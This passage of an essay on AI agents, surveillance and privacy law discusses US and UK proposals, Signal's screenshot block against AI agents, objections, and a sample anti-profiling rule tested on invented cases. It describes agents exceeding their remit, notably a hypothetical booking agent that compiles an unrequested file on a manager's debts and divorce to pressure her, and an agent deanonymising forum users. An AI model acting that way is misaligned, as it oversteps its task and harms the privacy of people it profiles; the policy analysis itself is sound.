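Several bills in Congress would restrict companies. The *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Markey's office includes the Stop Spying Bosses Act, which would strictly limit the personal information that employers collect about workers, forbid employers to sell it, and let workers see and correct it. The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to children inside chatbots and limit how much a chatbot can remember about a child. A Senate committee advanced that bill in August 2026, according to *AI Policy* from EPIC, a privacy research group.

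None of the bills in Markey's agenda deals with surveillance by the state. A separate bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would have stopped government agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024, but the Senate did not. The bill would have restricted the purchase of the data, whichever AI system the agency later used to analyse it.

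Some states have acted where Congress has not, mostly on deepfakes and chatbots. EPIC reports that attempts in Congress to override state AI laws have failed so far, but that a December 2025 executive order directs federal officials to challenge those laws in court.

Privacy International (2025), a campaign group based in London, asked a committee of the UK Parliament to hold AI to the same human rights rules as any other technology, to treat it as infrastructure that people come to depend on, and to protect those affected by particular uses. The first request can be met without waiting for a new law, but existing law is less effective where it assumes a human wrongdoer. Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit* points out that the UK's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to gain access that a person *knows* is unauthorised. If an agent goes beyond its task and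 its operator finds out only afterwards, it may be impossible to show that anyone knew the access was unauthorised.

EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, has called for "strict limits" on the data available to AI agents, according to Antena 3's *Marele pericol al agenților AI din telefoane*, which relays a report by Politico.

### Signal's block on screenshots

On 20 November 2026, days after Reuters reported that Meta's agent Muse had read Signal messages, Signal announced that its app would restrict screenshots on phones to stop AI agents from reading chats. Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. But a message on a screen is no longer encrypted, so an assistant that reads the screen can copy it to a server that Signal doesn't control.

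Signal's block on AI agents is on by default on iPhones with the latest system. On Android phones, it turns on when the app detects an assistant trying to read the screen, according to TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats*. Users can turn it off on both. A barrier like this needs no investigator or court, because it acts before anyone has taken the information. It can also get in the way of legitimate uses, since someone who wants to keep a copy of a threatening message has to turn it off first.

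According to Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents*, Signal's screenshot block does not protect a conversation if the other person has switched it off. One person's consent therefore exposes both, and Etzioni's rule has the same weakness. Signal calls the block incomplete. It can't reliably prevent screenshots on Macs, and it doesn't stop agents that reach messages in other ways.

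For that reason, Signal has also asked the operating-system makers Apple, Google and Microsoft for better ways to keep agents out of sensitive apps and for more information about what their agents read, according to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026). If the companies agree, an app's refusal to admit agents would hold across the whole device, but only a law could force them to do this.

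Udbhav Tiwari, who is responsible for strategy at Signal, told Politico that governments could ask technology companies for whatever their AI agents have collected, without breaking encryption. His prediction follows from how such agents work, though Signal has a product to defend. A rule that binds only states would let companies collect the data that states later ask for.

### Objections and replies

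People who publish something usually expect others to read it, and a rule against reading it would be absurd. Employers read job applicants' public work, historians read old letters, and voters look up candidates. An AI system that does the same seems to need no special rule.

An AI system can connect a thousand posts that no ordinary reader would. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified two-thirds of the Hacker News users in their test for a few dollars each. People who posted under a pseudonym had agreed to let others read each comment, but hardly to being identified from them. Shany argues more generally that AI surveillance differs from older methods in scope, speed and scale, and that a task we accept from humans may need a stronger justification when an AI system does it. A sensible rule would therefore allow AI systems to read posts but restrict compiling profiles from them. It would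 still have to allow for the work of reporters and scholars, who also compile profiles.

Agents also need personal data to be useful, as the title of AP's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) suggests. For example, an assistant needs to see a calendar to arrange a meeting. Even Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, accepts in Bloomberg's *AI Agents ‘Perilous’ for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says* (2026) that an effective agent needs access to data such as contacts and card details, which is why she considers such agents dangerous.

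But an agent that needs some of a person's data for a task doesn't need all of it, and it needn't pass on what it reads. ICO's *Innovation opportunities* describes agents that would work on a person's own device and report only a result, such as yes or no. An agent could compare several contracts for someone without telling any of the companies who that person is. This answers the objection for many errands, but it works less well for an assistant meant to keep track of its user's whole life, which will always hold a lot about the user's friends too. A strict rule would make such an assistant less useful, and lawmakers should admit this.

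Police and intelligence services can't ask a suspect's permission, so they have to justify surveillance on other grounds. Most people would accept AI analysis of a suspected bomber's messages. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights held that even bulk interception can be lawful if it has safeguards from start to finish, including independent approval at the outset, although it found that the UK's earlier system had lacked some of them.

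A bulk search for terrorists would mostly flag innocent people, just as a search for a rare illness mostly flags healthy people. Suppose that 600 people in a country of 60 million are planning attacks, and that a system flags 99 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 594 plotters and about 600,000 innocent people, so roughly one flag in a thousand would be right. Officers who checked 1,000 people a day would need 20 months to check them all. If the police instead searched 2,000 associates of known bombers, of whom 100 were plotting, the same system would flag 99 plotters and 19 innocent people.

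The narrower search is better for the police and for everyone else, though it misses plotters with no known associates. An agency could reply that it uses a flag only as a first filter and combines it with other evidence. That is reasonable if the other evidence is independent and the agency discards the flags it doesn't support. A rule can require both conditions, and an inspector can check whether the agency meets them.

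The last objection is that enforcing such a rule also requires surveillance. To find out whether an agent compiled a dossier, someone has to read its transcript, which may also contain its user's questions about an illness or a divorce. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack avoided this problem because they were reading about test agents. A regulator that demanded every customer's transcripts would build the kind of collection the rule is meant to prevent.

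One partial solution is for an operator to log only which sources an agent consulted about which people and whether it saved a file about them, leaving out the conversation itself. The operator could delete the log after a few months and let an inspector read a full transcript only when the log gives grounds for suspicion. The log would still reveal whom a user had asked about, and it would not include what the agent had inferred. An inspector would therefore notice an agent that read 40 pages about one stranger but miss one that guessed a person's illness from a single message. Any version of this rule that ordinary users could tolerate will leave some breaches undetected.

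### A sample rule and four cases

The following rule is an invented illustration. No legislature has proposed it.

> An operator may not use an AI system to build a profile of an identifiable person without that person's consent, unless a court has approved the profile of a named suspect in a serious crime. A profile is a collection of facts or guesses about a person's character, circumstances or behaviour. An operator that breaks this rule must delete the profile and compensate the person.

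It binds operators of every kind, including states, and it forbids compiling and inferring but not reading. The cases are invented too.

In some cases the rule forbids too much. For example, Nadia is about to pay a builder £20,000 in advance, and she asks an AI agent whether he has ever been bankrupt or convicted of fraud. The rule requires his consent, but a dishonest builder would refuse, so she couldn't check the builders she most needs to know about.

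Tom asks an agent to book a hall for a wedding. When the manager refuses him a discount, the agent compiles a file on her debts and divorce, looking for something that might change her mind. Tom never asked for this, so he can argue that he used the agent only to book a hall. A rule against using AI to profile people may therefore not cover the conduct that most alarms people about agents.

A university collects messages from 500 volunteers and builds a model of each person to study loneliness. The rule permits this because all the volunteers have agreed. The messages also mention thousands of friends who have not agreed, and the rule forbids the researchers from profiling them. The study doesn't need those profiles, and the rule seems to give the right result here.

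Suppose an interior ministry buys phone location records for three million people and uses an AI system to score how likely each person is to join a violent protest. The rule forbids the whole project because nobody has consented and no court has named a suspect. But if the ministry tells no one, people won't know they were scored and so can't complain. Shany criticises human rights enforcement in general for relying on individual victims, since the harm from AI systems is often dispersed and hidden.

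One amendment can deal with all three failures.

> An operator is responsible for any profile of an identifiable person that its AI system builds, *whether or not anyone asked for it*. A profile is lawful only if the person has freely agreed to its purpose, if a court has approved it for a named suspect in a serious crime, *or if it uses official public records to answer a specific question that the operator needs answered before dealing with that person*. *The operator must record whom its systems profiled and why, and an independent inspector may examine the record and the systems at any time.* An operator that breaks this rule must delete the profile, *tell the person* and compensate them.

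Nadia can now check the builder's bankruptcies and convictions, but not his marriage. Tom has to delete the file, tell the manager about it and compensate her. That is hard on him if he couldn't have prevented it, so a legislature might let him recover the money from the developer. The volunteers' position doesn't change. The ministry's project is still unlawful, but an inspector can now discover it without waiting for a complaint. This works only if the inspector also has access to the security services, which governments have usually insisted on exempting.

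The amended rule still fails in at least one important case. A reporter who uses an agent to trace a minister's hidden properties has no consent or court order, and she isn't about to do business with him. She also needs company records, leaked papers and guesses as well as official registers. The GDPR leaves exemptions for journalism to each country. A legislature that adopted this rule would have to write its own exemption, and then decide whether a blogger with an agent counts as a journalist.
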